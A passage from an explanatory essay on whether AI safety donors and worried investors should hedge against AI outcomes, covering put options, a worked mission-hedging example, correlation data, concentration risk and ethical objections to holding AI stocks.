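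The disagreement is therefore partly about how a catastrophe would unfold. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* asks why people worried about AI don't keep renewing long-dated puts, unless they expect a catastrophe to be almost instantaneous. That is a fair question for people who expect wars or financial panics along the way. But someone who expects AI companies to prosper until a sudden takeover can refuse to buy puts without being inconsistent, and so can someone who agrees with Cowen about the alarm but thinks the protection is too expensive. One forum writer wanted to insure against a crash at any time in the next 4 to 20 years and found no suitable product. A fund that bet on market turbulence had lost 90 per cent of its value in about five years.

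### Why donors might choose differently

A household mainly wants money in the futures where it would otherwise be poor, while a donor wants money in the futures where it can do the most good. A donor who funds AI safety research might therefore buy AI shares even if they expect to earn less from them than from other investments.

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to come soon or late. Suppose also that AI shares will be worth 1.8 times their current value if it comes soon and 0.4 times if it comes late, while a diversified fund will be worth 1.2 times its current value either way. The AI shares are worth less on average (1.1 against 1.2). But if safety grants do three times as much good when AI comes soon, holding the AI shares lets a donor do about a fifth more good on average (2.9 against 2.4). Investors call choosing assets that pay off when grants do more good mission hedging. If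 grants do only half as much good when AI comes soon, because there is too little time to use the results, the diversified fund lets the donor do more good (0.9 against 0.65).

This example leaves out a small donor's concern for their own living standard. It also treats each unit of money as equally useful to the cause, which is reasonable when many other people give to the same cause. A forum commenter used a similar argument to recommend AI shares to donors. If AI turned out to matter less than expected, the donors would be poorer, but their money would also have been less useful.

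*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* tests the idea with a more detailed model and data up to 2022. It usually finds that adding AI shares is worse than adding a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. One reason is that AI shares may not follow AI progress closely. In the data, the correlation with yearly progress on AI tests was 0.17 for an index of chip makers and 0.15 for the S&P 500. Even for a simple portfolio of AI shares, the correlation would probably be no higher than 0.3, according to the essay.

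The data are from before ChatGPT, when few publicly traded companies worked mainly on AI. AI now drives the prices of many large companies, so the correlation may have risen. The essay also calls its assumptions about the value of money a weak point. Its main version assumes that faster AI progress makes each grant more valuable. In another version, money keeps growing until advanced AI arrives, and no reasonable settings favour mission hedging. Another forum writer used a spreadsheet to calculate that a donor should hold 8.2 per cent of their money in AI shares, but called the settings fairly arbitrary.

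Donors also have to consider what other donors own. *AI stocks could crash* notes that much of the wealth behind AI safety already rises and falls with AI shares. The foundation Good Ventures still appears to have investments in Meta, and other donors own part of Anthropic. Some donors hold these assets deliberately as a mission hedge. If such assets make up most of the field's money, a new donor could help more by holding something else, so that grants can continue after a crash.

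The risk is greatest for donors with all their money in one company. *Most donors get risk wrong* points out that some such donors demand very rigorous evidence before giving, yet keep their wealth in one AI company's shares. Shares in chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in one month. A mission hedge doesn't require this concentration, because a single company can fail even while AI advances quickly.

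Some people object to such investments on principle. One forum commenter compares AI safety donors who hold AI stocks to climate donors who hold oil stocks, and wants them to sell. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no new money, so the direct harm may be small. But a donor whose fortune depends on AI companies might hesitate to fund work that would slow them down.
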